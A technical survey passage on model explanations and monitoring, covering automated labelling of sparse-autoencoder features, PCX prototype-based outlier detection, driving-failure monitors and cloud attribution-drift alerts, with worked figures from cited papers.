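*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with people. Four AI models classified images and explained their answers in formats ranging from plain sentences to formal logic. Another model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as whether its claims matched the image and whether it mentioned features that distinguished the class from the alternatives.

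Three researchers rated a sample of 192 explanations with the same instructions. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation above 0.60 with the researchers' average on six of the nine qualities. The correlation was 0.656 for mentioning distinguishing features, the quality most important to the paper's findings.

This supports using the judge to compare formats or models over many explanations, but the ratings are too imprecise to rely on for a single explanation. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the judge is too generous. If the judge rated every explanation exactly one point higher than the researchers did, the correlation would still be perfect. A team that wants to reject all explanations below 3 would need to know how often the judge and the researchers agree on whether an explanation scores below 3.

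The judge model had access to the image and the explanation but not to the classifier's internal activations. If the explanation for "dog" mentions floppy ears, the judge can check whether the dog in the image has them, but not whether the classifier used them. High agreement between the judge and people is therefore evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to how the classifier made its decision.

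### Generating images to test a label

Tests of faithfulness have to measure how the unit itself responds. One approach is to generate images from the unit's label and check whether they activate the unit more than other images do. If the label is "palm tree", for example, a tester might compare 50 generated pictures of palm trees with 50 ordinary photographs. An AUC near 1 would mean that the palm trees reliably activate the unit more than the photographs do, and an AUC near 0.5 would mean that the label is probably wrong.

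A label can have a high AUC and still be incomplete. As with the snorkel, the image generator may add something else that activates the unit, such as a beach behind the palm trees. A unit labeled "palm trees" would also pass the original test if it responded to watermarks as well as palm trees.

The opposite approach is to start with the label and predict which existing examples will activate the unit. Researchers have developed it mainly for language models, which have so many features that labelling them by hand is especially slow.

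### Labelling millions of features in a language model

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features that are easier to name. An SAE can have millions of features. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI introduced a way to label neurons automatically, which others have since applied to SAE features. An AI model reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation. A second copy of the model sees only the explanation and new passages, and predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

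Suppose a feature's real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 10 and 0. If the simulation predicts 0, 0, 8 and 2, the correlation is 0.97. If it predicts 8, 0, 0 and 2, the correlation is −0.44, because its strongest predicted activation is on the wrong token.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the procedure much cheaper. They showed Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, 40 short passages for each feature and estimated that explaining a million features would cost $200. That estimate looks low, because the passages alone contain 1,280 tokens per feature, which would cost about $440 per million features at the token price implied by their scoring costs. Even so, paying one crowd worker to judge each of the million features would cost far more: $100,000 at the rate in the first ImageNet audit.

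Scoring the explanations costs more. In the detection test, an AI model reads an explanation and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model reads passages with certain words marked and predicts whether those words activate the feature. The table scales the paper's costs up from 100,000 features to a million, using 100 passages per feature.

| Scoring method | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
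|---|---|---|
| Detection | $5,880 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $187,000 | $2.19 million |

The cheaper tests are not necessarily worse. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 explanations against 700 passages. Fuzzing scores correlated with their ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. An even cheaper test, which compares embeddings of the explanation and the passages, would cost about $500 for a million features, but its correlation was only 0.32.

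Costs rise quickly with a more expensive model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 to label 540 features with GPT-4.1, of which $5 went on explanations and $45 on scoring. That is about nine cents per feature, almost as much as the crowd workers earned for one judgement. At that rate, a million features would cost about $93,000. Teams can save most of this by scoring only a sample, but then most labels have no score of their own.

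### What the scores leave out

Some labels are too vague to be useful even if they are partly correct. Paulo and colleagues give the example "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", followed by a note about identity, community or competition. This label scored 0.70 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, where guessing gives about 0.5. A label for feminine pronouns and nouns indicating a female presence scored 0.95 and 0.88.

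The choice of examples also affects the label. An explanation based only on the strongest activations tends to be specific but often fails on weaker ones, while one based on the whole range can be too broad. The ImageNet labels had a similar problem, since people confirmed fewer of the spurious features when they looked beyond the most activating images.

Scores can also overstate how good an explanation is, because the tests use equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. In ordinary text, an SAE feature is typically active in less than 0.01% of passages. At a rate of 0.01%, 100 of a million passages would activate the feature. An explanation that correctly classifies 90% of both kinds would find 90 of those 100, but it would also wrongly select about 100,000 others. This matters a lot to someone who uses the label to predict when the feature will be active, but little to someone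 who already sees that it is active and wants to know what it means.

Other features may be important in an audit but activate too rarely to give the explaining model enough examples to label them well. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 30% of the features in an average layer activated no more than 200 times over 10 million tokens, and 15% never activated. Using text closer to the SAE's training data reduced the share that never activated to 1%.

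Some features are easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the input that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one, with a detection score of 0.6, that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description based on the input. They therefore strengthened such features artificially and tested whether an explanation fitted the resulting text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a poor score doesn't always mean that a feature has no clear role.

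Using a stronger model may help, but the evidence is mixed. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 70B scored about the same, and that both were similar to human ones. *FADE* (2025) found that stronger models wrote better descriptions on nearly every measure. It also suggests that a slightly inaccurate description is more likely to fail in a larger SAE, because each feature covers a narrower concept. Paulo and colleagues, however, found higher scores for larger SAEs, so this effect may depend on the test.

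### Agents that revise their labels

Newer systems test and revise their explanations instead of accepting the first one. *SAGE* (2025) uses several GPT-5 agents to propose four initial explanations for each feature, design tests, analyse the results and review the conclusions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar system that writes passages that should or shouldn't activate a feature, including borderline cases, and measures the actual activations. By default it stops after three rounds, or earlier if the explanation correctly predicts at least 80% of the test results and the system's stated confidence reaches 85%.

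This finds mistakes better than asking a model to look at the same examples again. If the explanation is "German verbs" but the feature responds only to modal verbs such as "können", testing ordinary verbs will expose the error. The agents can still miss an unexpected use of the feature if none of them tests for it, and an 80% threshold accepts explanations that fail one test in five.

The extra tests also take more computation. SAGE's evaluation covered ten randomly chosen features per layer, which is enough to compare methods but not to find out how many of a million labels are wrong. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rate a larger sample of 100 features for each SAE method, and checks those ratings against human annotators. But it samples only from features that passed filters for activation strength and number of contexts. The average rating therefore describes the features that are easiest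 to interpret, and an auditor can't assume that the rest are as clear.

### Following one answer through a language model

A label describes what a feature responds to, while an attribution graph shows how features combine to produce a particular answer. Each point in the graph is an active feature, and each link shows how strongly one feature affects another. A person removes weak links, groups related features and works out what the remaining paths do. To check this interpretation, the person can suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes as expected.

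Anthropic applied this method to its Claude models in 2025. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company reported that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a paper from the same project, reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

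Automatic labels can shorten this work because people can read a name for each feature instead of a page of examples. But the labelling agents from 2025 and 2026 examine features one at a time, so someone still has to decide which features belong together and whether the paths between them explain the answer. At three hours per graph, one person would need more than a year and a half to analyze a thousand short prompts. At the success rate Anthropic reported, about 750 of those prompts would still lack a satisfying explanation.

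## Can an explanation flag a single wrong or unusual prediction automatically?

Three hours per answer is far too long for an output check. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) avoid most of the reading by automatically comparing the explanation of each new prediction with those of earlier predictions of the same class, so a person looks only at the unusual ones. Dreyer and colleagues introduced PCX in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, where they also warned about hundreds of concepts per prediction. SpRAy also groups explanations, but PCX keeps the groups as a standard for judging later predictions.

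### A typical pattern for each class

PCX starts with the training images of one class. For each image, it computes how much each concept in a chosen layer contributed to the class score, as CRP does. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, this gives a list $\nu$ of 512 concept relevances for each prediction, one per channel. PCX then divides the list by the sum of its absolute values, so that each number becomes a share of the whole.

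Next, it fits a Gaussian mixture to the lists. Each Gaussian is a cloud of points with a centre $\mu_i$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, which describes how much each concept varies and which concepts rise and fall together. For class $k$, the mixture is

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Each centre is a prototype. Because a centre is an average and not a picture, PCX illustrates it with the nearest training image. For the class "hen", eight prototypes separated brown, white and black birds, among others.

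The score of a new prediction is its log-likelihood, $L^k(\nu) = \log p^k(\nu)$, and a low score means that the model used its concepts in an unusual way. To find out what was unusual, PCX subtracts the prototype:

$$\Delta = \nu - \mu_i$$

Large positive entries are concepts that the model used more than normal, and large negative entries are concepts that it used less.

Suppose "flamingo" has one prototype, in which red colour has a relevance of 0.6 and water 0.2, and ignore all other concepts. Each relevance has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two vary independently. A new picture has relevances of 0.4 for red and 0.5 for water, so $\Delta = (-0.2,\ 0.3)$. That is two standard deviations too little red and three too much water, and the score is

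$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(2^2 + 3^2) - \log(2\pi \times 0.1 \times 0.1) = -6.5 + 2.77 = -3.73$$

A picture that matched the prototype exactly would score 2.77. If the team sets its threshold so that 5% of normal flamingo pictures score below it, the threshold is about −0.23, and the new picture triggers an alarm.

The covariance matters because some combinations of concepts are more common than others. Pictures with a lot of water may show a smaller bird and therefore less red. If the correlation between the two concepts is −0.8, the formula gives 9.4 instead of 13 (4 + 9), so the picture is less unusual. But a picture with two standard deviations too much red and three too much water would get 63.

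Whether a prediction counts as unusual also depends on the number of prototypes. A second prototype for flamingos standing in water, with relevances of 0.4 and 0.45, would make the new picture ordinary.

An unusual prediction can still be correct. In one of the paper's examples, VGG-16 correctly recognised an ostrich behind a fence, and PCX flagged the prediction because the fence had contributed so much. In another, a network correctly recognised a bald eagle exhibit hanging in a room. A reviewer might want to know how much the fence influenced the first prediction, but could safely ignore the second.

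PCX needs one forward and one backward pass per prediction. At the speed assumed earlier, a million predictions would take about 50 minutes. A new model needs new prototypes, which means explaining its training images again. For ImageNet, that would take about an hour.

### Detecting the wrong kind of image

A bird classifier given a photograph of a bedroom will still name a bird. The photograph is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, a kind of input absent from the training data. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether PCX could separate such images from normal ones, and compared it with three standard detectors that don't use explanations.

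The simplest detector uses softmax confidence, the probability the model gives to its top class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that this probability tends to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones or predictions on out-of-distribution inputs, although it is a poor measure of how likely the model is to be right.

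Energy uses the class scores $f_c(x)$ before the model turns them into probabilities:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

In a two-class model, scores of 10 and 5 give the top class a probability of 99.3%, and so do scores of 2 and −3. The energies are about −10 and −2, so energy preserves a difference that softmax discards. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested energy on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal inputs, the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted was 18 percentage points lower with energy than with softmax confidence.

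The last detector, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the model's activations are from the average for a class, accounting for their covariance. It is mathematically similar to PCX but uses activations instead of relevances.

The table shows the average AUC over three networks and four sets of outside images. CUB-200 is a dataset of 200 bird species.

| Detector | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
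|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.959 |
| Energy | 0.874 | 0.895 | 0.996 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 0.647 | 0.843 |
| PCX, plain distance to the prototype | 0.971 | 0.809 | 0.988 |
| PCX, Gaussian likelihood | 0.980 | 0.872 | 0.991 |

PCX was clearly the best on birds, while energy was slightly better on the other two datasets. Much of PCX's lead on birds came from EfficientNet, where energy's AUC was only 0.477 on one set of outside images, worse than guessing. Averaged over the other two networks, energy scored 0.957 and PCX 0.985. The ImageNet results cover only the first 50 classes, which are all animals, so images of places and textures should be fairly easy to distinguish from them.

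Energy also needs no backward pass, because it uses class scores the model has already computed. A team could therefore flag predictions with energy and compute PCX only for those. The reviewer would still learn which concepts were unusual, and the team would need to explain only a few thousand predictions instead of a million.

### Outliers from similar classes

Bedrooms look very different from birds, so Dreyer and colleagues also tested PCX on outliers that are harder to recognise. They fitted prototypes to eight ImageNet classes from one animal family, such as eight kinds of cat, and tested whether PCX could pick out images of five other classes from the same family. They repeated this seven times for each of seven families.

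The AUC fell to 0.709 for VGG-16, 0.788 for ResNet-18 and 0.828 for EfficientNet. These are averages over many layers, and the later layers did better. With activations in place of relevances, the AUC was between 0.543 and 0.608. This is good evidence that prototypes work better when built from relevances, probably because relevances leave out features in the image that are irrelevant to the prediction.

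The test did not include softmax confidence or energy, so it doesn't show that PCX would beat them on difficult cases. The outliers were pictures of classes the network had learned, and it may have classified many of them correctly. Neither experiment measured how often PCX flags predictions that are wrong or rest on a spurious feature, which is the main purpose of an output check.

### Typical predictions can be faulty

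PCX flags unusual predictions, so it can miss a spurious feature that is common in the training data. In ImageNet's "carton" class, the prototype's most characteristic concept was a Chinese watermark across the whole picture. A prediction that relies on this watermark is typical for the class and gets a normal score. The copyright tag on a fifth of the horse pictures could also have had its own prototype because it was common.

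Rarer cues are easier to catch. Some carton pictures contain a cat sitting in the carton, and VGG-16 used the cat as evidence for "carton". With a single prototype, these predictions were outliers, even though their softmax confidence was high enough to pass a confidence check. But when Dreyer and colleagues added prototypes, one of them represented the cat pictures, so using a cat to recognise a carton counted as typical. Using few prototypes isn't a simple fix, because more prototypes improved outlier detection in the test with similar classes.

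A spurious feature can also prevent an OOD input from being flagged. VGG-16 labelled a blurred image from outside ImageNet "Windsor tie", and PCX classified the prediction as normal. Many training images of Windsor ties are low-resolution, so blur had become one of the concepts typical of the class.

People therefore have to vet the prototypes before using them as a standard. Vetting eight prototypes for each of 1,000 classes would take one person 100 hours, at 45 seconds per prototype. The work doesn't grow with the number of predictions, and it can also reveal problems in the data. Dreyer and colleagues found tigers in the class "tiger cat", and buses in "passenger car", which is supposed to contain railway carriages. One prototype for "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, consisted of men in uniform whose heads were outside the crop.

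Once someone has found a bad prototype, the system can attach a warning to every prediction close to it. Dreyer and colleagues suggest this for a prototype of "buckeye" (a kind of chestnut) that shows the whole tree and not the fruit. It would also work for the cats in cartons. It would be less useful for the watermark if the only "carton" prototype consists mainly of that concept, because nearly every carton would get a warning. The team would then have to set a separate limit on the watermark's relevance or retrain the model. Vetting also depends on people recognising the fault, which the user studies suggest they often fail to do.

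### Thirty images and 512 concepts

Dreyer and colleagues warn that covariance estimates become unstable with few data points. A covariance matrix for 512 concepts has 131,328 separate numbers to estimate. CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per species, and 30 points can vary in at most 29 independent directions. The estimated variation in the other 483 directions is zero, so any deviation there would look infinitely unlikely unless the software adds some variation artificially. The score then depends partly on how much it adds.

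PCX still did well on CUB-200, so the problem is manageable at least when the outside images are very different from birds. Plain distance to the prototype, which needs no covariance, was only slightly worse there (0.971 against 0.980). The covariance helped much more on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class (0.809 for plain distance against 0.872). A team with little data can therefore start with plain distance. Using few prototypes also makes sense, because eight prototypes for a species with 30 images would leave about four images each.

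### Fifty thousand alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If a share $\pi$ of predictions is faulty, and the detector flags a share $d$ of the faulty predictions and a share $a$ of the normal ones, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

Suppose a model makes one million predictions and 0.1% of them are faulty. A detector that catches 95% of faulty predictions and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones would flag 950 faulty predictions and 49,950 normal ones. Fewer than 2% of the 50,900 alarms would be real, and reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take about 424 hours.

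Reducing the false alarms helps a lot, as the table shows for a detector that somehow still catches 95% of the faults.

| False alarms among normal predictions | Total alarms | Real alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,900 | 1.9% | 424 hours |
| 1% | 10,940 | 8.7% | 91 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,949 | 49% | 16 hours |

A stricter threshold also misses more faults. The following estimates assume that the scores of normal and faulty predictions follow bell curves of equal width. Catching 95% of faults at a 5% false-alarm rate requires an AUC of about 0.99. At 0.98, the AUC that PCX reached on CUB-200, the detector would catch about 90% of faults at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 43% at 0.1%. At 0.80, which is typical of the test with similar animals, it would catch about a third of faults even at a 5% false-alarm rate, and a reviewer would have to read 50,000 alarms to find 325 faults.

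A much larger share of alarms are real when faults are common. If 5% of predictions were faulty, half of the original detector's alarms would be real. Faults could become this common after a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, and a sudden rise in alarms would itself be a useful sign of drift.

Reviewers would also need to recognise a real fault among dozens of false alarms. PCX's list of overused concepts should make this quicker than reading a whole explanation, but only if the concepts are named correctly. An automatic search like the one in the chest X-ray study could supply some of the names and judgements.

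### Predicting when a simulated car will leave the road

Nobody can spend 30 seconds reviewing an alarm in a moving car, so the monitor has to be accurate enough for the car to slow down or hand over control automatically. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether saliency maps could predict when a car steered by the DAVE-2 network would leave the road in a driving simulator.

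ThirdEye makes a SmoothGrad map of each camera image and reduces it to one number. One of the two best versions measures how much the map changes between frames, on the theory that rapid changes are a sign of trouble. If $h_{t,p}$ is the score of pixel $p$ at time $t$ and there are $n$ pixels, the paper gives the formula as

$$s_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p \big(h_{t,p} - h_{t-1,p}\big)$$

In the formula as written, increases and decreases cancel, so $s_t$ would be zero if a hot spot moved from the road to a tree without changing in size or brightness. The paper describes the scores as strictly positive, so the software may well use absolute values.

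ThirdEye takes the highest score in each short window of time and raises an alarm if that score is above a threshold that normal driving exceeds 5% of the time. It needs no examples of failures. Its evaluation used 349 failures caused by bad weather, poor light and deliberately flawed versions of the steering network. The baseline was SelfOracle, which uses only the camera images and not the steering network. SelfOracle learns to compress and rebuild images of normal driving, and a large error in the rebuilt image marks the scene as unusual. In its original evaluation, *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), SelfOracle anticipated 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with false alarms in 1% of normal driving.

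*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) later retested both monitors on the same benchmarks and added deep ensembles. An ensemble consists of several steering networks trained from different random starting points, and the monitor raises an alarm when their steering angles diverge. The table gives precision (the share of alarms that are real), recall (the share of failures caught) and $F_3$, which combines the two but weights recall much more heavily. All figures are percentages.

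| Monitor | Precision, 2022 | Recall, 2022 | $F_3$, 2022 | Precision, 2024 | Recall, 2024 | $F_3$, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 44 | 99 | 85 | 24 | 88 | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 31 | 86 | 57 | 60 | 79 | 75 |
| Ensemble of 5 | – | – | – | 78 | 94 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | – | – | – | 96 | 94 | 94 |

The ranking of ThirdEye and SelfOracle reversed between the first paper and the 2024 paper. The 2024 paper matched the time windows to each simulation's actual frame rate and used the best threshold for each monitor, and both choices affect the results. SelfOracle's score in the first paper may also have been too low. For extreme weather, that paper reports a precision of 23%, a recall of 87% and an $F_3$ of 33, but this precision and recall would normally give an $F_3$ of about 68. Averaging over simulations could explain some of the gap.

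In the new test, ThirdEye beat SelfOracle only when the steering network itself was flawed and the weather was good, with an $F_3$ of 84 compared with 57. The camera images look fairly normal in that situation, so it makes sense that information about the network would help. But the ensembles reached at least 93 on the same failures.

An ensemble requires a team to train several networks and keep them all in memory, but ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles because it had to compute a saliency map for each image. The five-network ensemble took 2.5 milliseconds per image, so ThirdEye must have needed at least a quarter of a second, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about three and a half metres.

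Precision would be even lower on a real road, where failures are rarer than in the test. At one decision per second, a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 180 false alarms in every hour of normal driving. The ensembles' thresholds were set for 0.1%, or about four an hour.

### Other monitors from 2024 to 2026

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* also extends PCX to flood outlines and car boxes, comparing each one with its nearest prototype. This can single out one unusual detection among several ordinary ones in the same photograph, so a reviewer has to check only that one.

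Other explanations can also provide a score for flagging unusual inputs. *Cluster Paths* (2025) groups the activations in several layers and records each image's path, which is the sequence of groups it falls into. An image with a rare path is probably out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that the model would classify differently. The distance from an input to its counterfactual provides the OOD score, and the same counterfactual explains the score without further computation.

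*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) looks for a set of pixels that guarantees the prediction even if the other pixels change slightly. For two networks that recognise handwritten digits, the size of this set was a better sign of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs than softmax confidence. The OOD images were traffic signs and ordinary photographs, which look nothing like digits. Softmax confidence is also a fairly weak baseline. In the PCX experiments, energy beat softmax confidence on two of the three datasets.

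Some monitors have the explanation built in. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a classifier that assigns each stretch of a signal to the nearest concept prototype and then predicts the class from those concepts. The distance to the prototypes shows how well the concepts fit, without extra computation. Softmax confidence can't show this, because the classifier computes it after assigning the concepts, and it can be high even when none of them fits well. The paper also found that prototypes from two other methods, which learn by reconstructing the signal, were not a reliable basis for OOD detection, so the distance doesn't work with every kind of prototype.

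*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) explains errors by the driving conditions instead of the model's internal concepts. Its monitor uses readable rules about when the perception system is unreliable. On the study's driving data, the monitor improved safety more than leading alternatives while still letting the car operate. Engineers can check such rules in advance, but the rules can cover only conditions the system measures.

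### Testing whether internal information adds anything

An explanation-based monitor can work well and still be unnecessary if the model's outputs already contain the same warning. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this for monitors that use internal activations. Of its two models, LaneSegNet maps the lanes around a car and VAD plans the car's path.

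One monitor for LaneSegNet fitted a Gaussian mixture to the activations and scored how unusual each frame was, much as PCX does with relevances. Its AUC for predicting large errors in the map was 0.729. Rejecting the frames above the alarm threshold, about 16% of the total, reduced the average error in the rest by only 5.6%, because many unusual frames had good maps and many ordinary ones had bad maps. A monitor trained on examples of large errors did better, with an AUC of 0.780.

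But a monitor reached an AUC of 0.825 using only properties of the finished map, such as lane curvature, the consistency of lane width and the model's confidence. When Advani and colleagues added the activations to this monitor, the AUC changed by −0.0135 (95% confidence interval −0.0347 to 0.0080), so there was no sign of a benefit. For VAD, activations alone gave 0.868, while the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path gave 0.924.

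The VAD comparison could be circular, because the monitor receives the planned path and the error is that path's distance from the real one. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with failures that depend on information the monitor didn't have, such as the positions of other road users and the edge of the road. Adding the activations still gave no clear improvement.

These results concern activations, and PCX's relevances separated similar animals much better than activations did. Relevances could therefore provide information that Advani and colleagues' monitors lacked. To test this, a team could train one monitor on the model's outputs alone and another on the outputs plus the PCX score, then compare how many wrong predictions each catches at the same rate of false alarms. Dreyer and colleagues compared PCX with softmax confidence and energy separately, so their results show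 which method works best alone but not whether PCX catches faults that the other two miss.

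## Where are explanations already produced routinely, and what do they check there?

Cloud providers already offer monitors that compute explanations on a schedule. The monitors check whether a model's use of its inputs has changed on average, which is easier than finding a single wrong prediction.

*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes a fault that such a monitor caught at Google in October 2019. Claudiu Gruia, an engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of users, received an alert that one feature had suddenly lost importance. Another team supplied that feature, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing from many examples. The model's accuracy had dropped too. Gruia retrained the model, and two other features made up for the loss.

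Here an explanation led directly to a repair. But Google reported the case while introducing a product, and simply counting missing values would probably have revealed the same fault.

Tracking accuracy would be more direct, but it requires knowing the correct answers. Taly and Sato point out that in fraud detection, lending and online advertising, these may arrive days, weeks or months after the prediction. Until then, a team can only monitor the model's inputs, its outputs, and measures computed from them, such as attributions.

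### Comparing average attributions

Google's monitor is for models of tabular data, where each column is a feature. A column such as income means the same thing in every row, so its average attribution is easy to interpret, unlike an average heatmap.

If $\phi_j(x)$ is the attribution of feature $j$ for input $x$, the method Taly and Sato describe compares its average size in live data and in training data:

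$$d_j = \Big|\,\underset{\text{live}}{\text{mean}}\,|\phi_j(x)| \;-\; \underset{\text{training}}{\text{mean}}\,|\phi_j(x)|\,\Big|$$

Suppose income moves the training predictions by 0.20 on average, up or down, and last week's predictions by 0.05. The difference is 0.15, in the same units as the model's output, and the team gets an alert if this is above its threshold.

According to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, the monitoring job runs every 24 hours by default and at most once an hour. The team chooses what share of predictions to log and who receives the alerts. After an alert, someone can look at how each feature has changed over time and decide whether to retrain the model, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*. The cause may be a broken data source or an ordinary seasonal change in the customers.

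Average attributions take less computation because they can be estimated from a sample of predictions. If the size of an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.2, then 10,000 predictions give an average accurate to about ±0.004, whether the model made a million predictions that day or a hundred million. But an average can hide a change in a small group. If a feature's attribution doubles for a typical 1% of predictions, its average rises by only 1%.

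Averaging absolute values also hides changes of direction. Suppose a lender's model uses a yes/no field for past defaults, with half of the applicants in each group. The field subtracts 0.1 from an applicant's score for "yes" and adds 0.1 for "no". If another team accidentally reverses the coding, the model rewards people who defaulted and penalises everyone else, but the average absolute value is still 0.1. Monitoring each input separately would also miss the mistake, because half of the entries are still "yes". Monitoring the inputs together might reveal that past defaults no longer go with, say, high debt.

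### Comparing ranks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, compares the order of the features instead. Let $f_i$ be the $i$-th most important feature in the training data, $f'_i$ the $i$-th most important in the live data, and $a(f)$ the attribution of feature $f$ in the training data. The score is

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

The score equals 1 if the features rank in the same order in the training and live data, and a score below 0.90 raises an alert. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the example of a college admissions model. In the training data, the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for the grade average and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, class rank comes first and the SAT score last. The numerator uses the training attributions in their live order, so it is 0.05 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.70/2 = 0.72.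 The denominator uses them in their training order and is 1.04, which gives a score of 0.69.

This rule misses some large changes. If only the SAT score and the grade average, the two most important features, swapped places, the rule's score would be 0.93 and there would be no alert. The sizes of the live attributions don't affect the rule's score as long as their order stays the same. With live attributions of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19, the SAT score's share of the total would fall from 56% to 35%, but the rule's score would still be a perfect 1.

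AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* shows what the system logs when the score is too low. The log entry gives one combined score and doesn't name a feature, so an engineer has to open the detailed report to find out which features' attributions changed.

AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, along with Clarify, the service that computes the attributions. Existing customers can keep using both. AWS's *Clarify availability change* directs users to the open-source SHAP library and to code they can run on a schedule in their own accounts. New customers can therefore still monitor attributions on AWS, but they have to maintain more of the system themselves.

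### Attributions against ordinary drift detection

An attribution monitor is worth the extra computation only if it catches something a simpler monitor misses. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a second classifier, trained to distinguish explanations of new data from explanations of old data. If the classifier's AUC is about 0.5, the monitored model is using its inputs in much the same way as before.

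They also made artificial datasets and changed them in known ways. The table shows which comparisons revealed each change.

| Change in the data | Inputs, one at a time | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs become slightly correlated | No | Yes | Yes |
| An input that the model ignores shifts | Yes | No | No |
| Two inputs exchange their ranges of values | Yes | No | Yes |

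For the first change, Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 samples before and after raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2. Separate tests on the two inputs detected no change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while the p-values for their attributions were below $10^{-147}$. This comparison overstates the advantage of attributions, because a detector that examines all the inputs together also catches the change, as the paper's summary of methods shows. However, such a detector would needlessly flag the second change, whereas attributions would not, because an unused input has a Shapley value of zero.

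In the third example, the model adds two inputs, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. After the inputs swap ranges, the sums have the same distribution as before, but each input contributes a different amount. More generally, Shapley values add up to the output minus a fixed average, so if the prediction changes, at least one Shapley value must change, but Shapley values can also change when the prediction stays the same.

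Mougan and colleagues treat this extra sensitivity as an advantage. But the rule that produced the right answers did not change in any of the three examples, so the model had little or nothing to unlearn. For a team that mainly cares about accuracy, the attribution alarms in the first and third examples would have been false alarms.

Attributions can also stay the same while accuracy collapses. Taly and Sato give an example with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The second input is always 0 in the training data, so a model that copies the first input is always right there, but it is always wrong in live use, where the second input is always 1. The second input's attribution is zero throughout and the first input hasn't changed, so the attributions don't drift. Monitoring the raw inputs would detect the change immediately.

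The relationship between inputs and correct answers can change even when the inputs stay the same. In a recession, for example, people with the same incomes and debts may become more likely to default. Attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they can't reveal this change. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such changes or predict a loss of accuracy. They also leave open whether it would work for images and text.

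### A false-positive rate that nearly doubled

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (*FMMO*, September 2026) reported a case in which attributions gave little warning of harm to a particular group. They used TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute Shapley values for models built from decision trees. One of their models, a random forest, predicted who would reoffend using COMPAS, a set of 7,214 records of US defendants. They altered the age and race data and compared the results. A false positive here is a person the model wrongly predicts will reoffend.

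| Group | False positives before | False positives after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.84% | 70.39% | 63.93% | 59.78% |
| Privileged | 10.17% | 36.17% | 67.98% | 63.63% |

Age wasn't among TreeSHAP's five most important features before or after the change, so an auditor reading only that list would have had no reason to suspect it. Zafar and colleagues conclude that stable explanations are a poor sign of fairness, which seems right.

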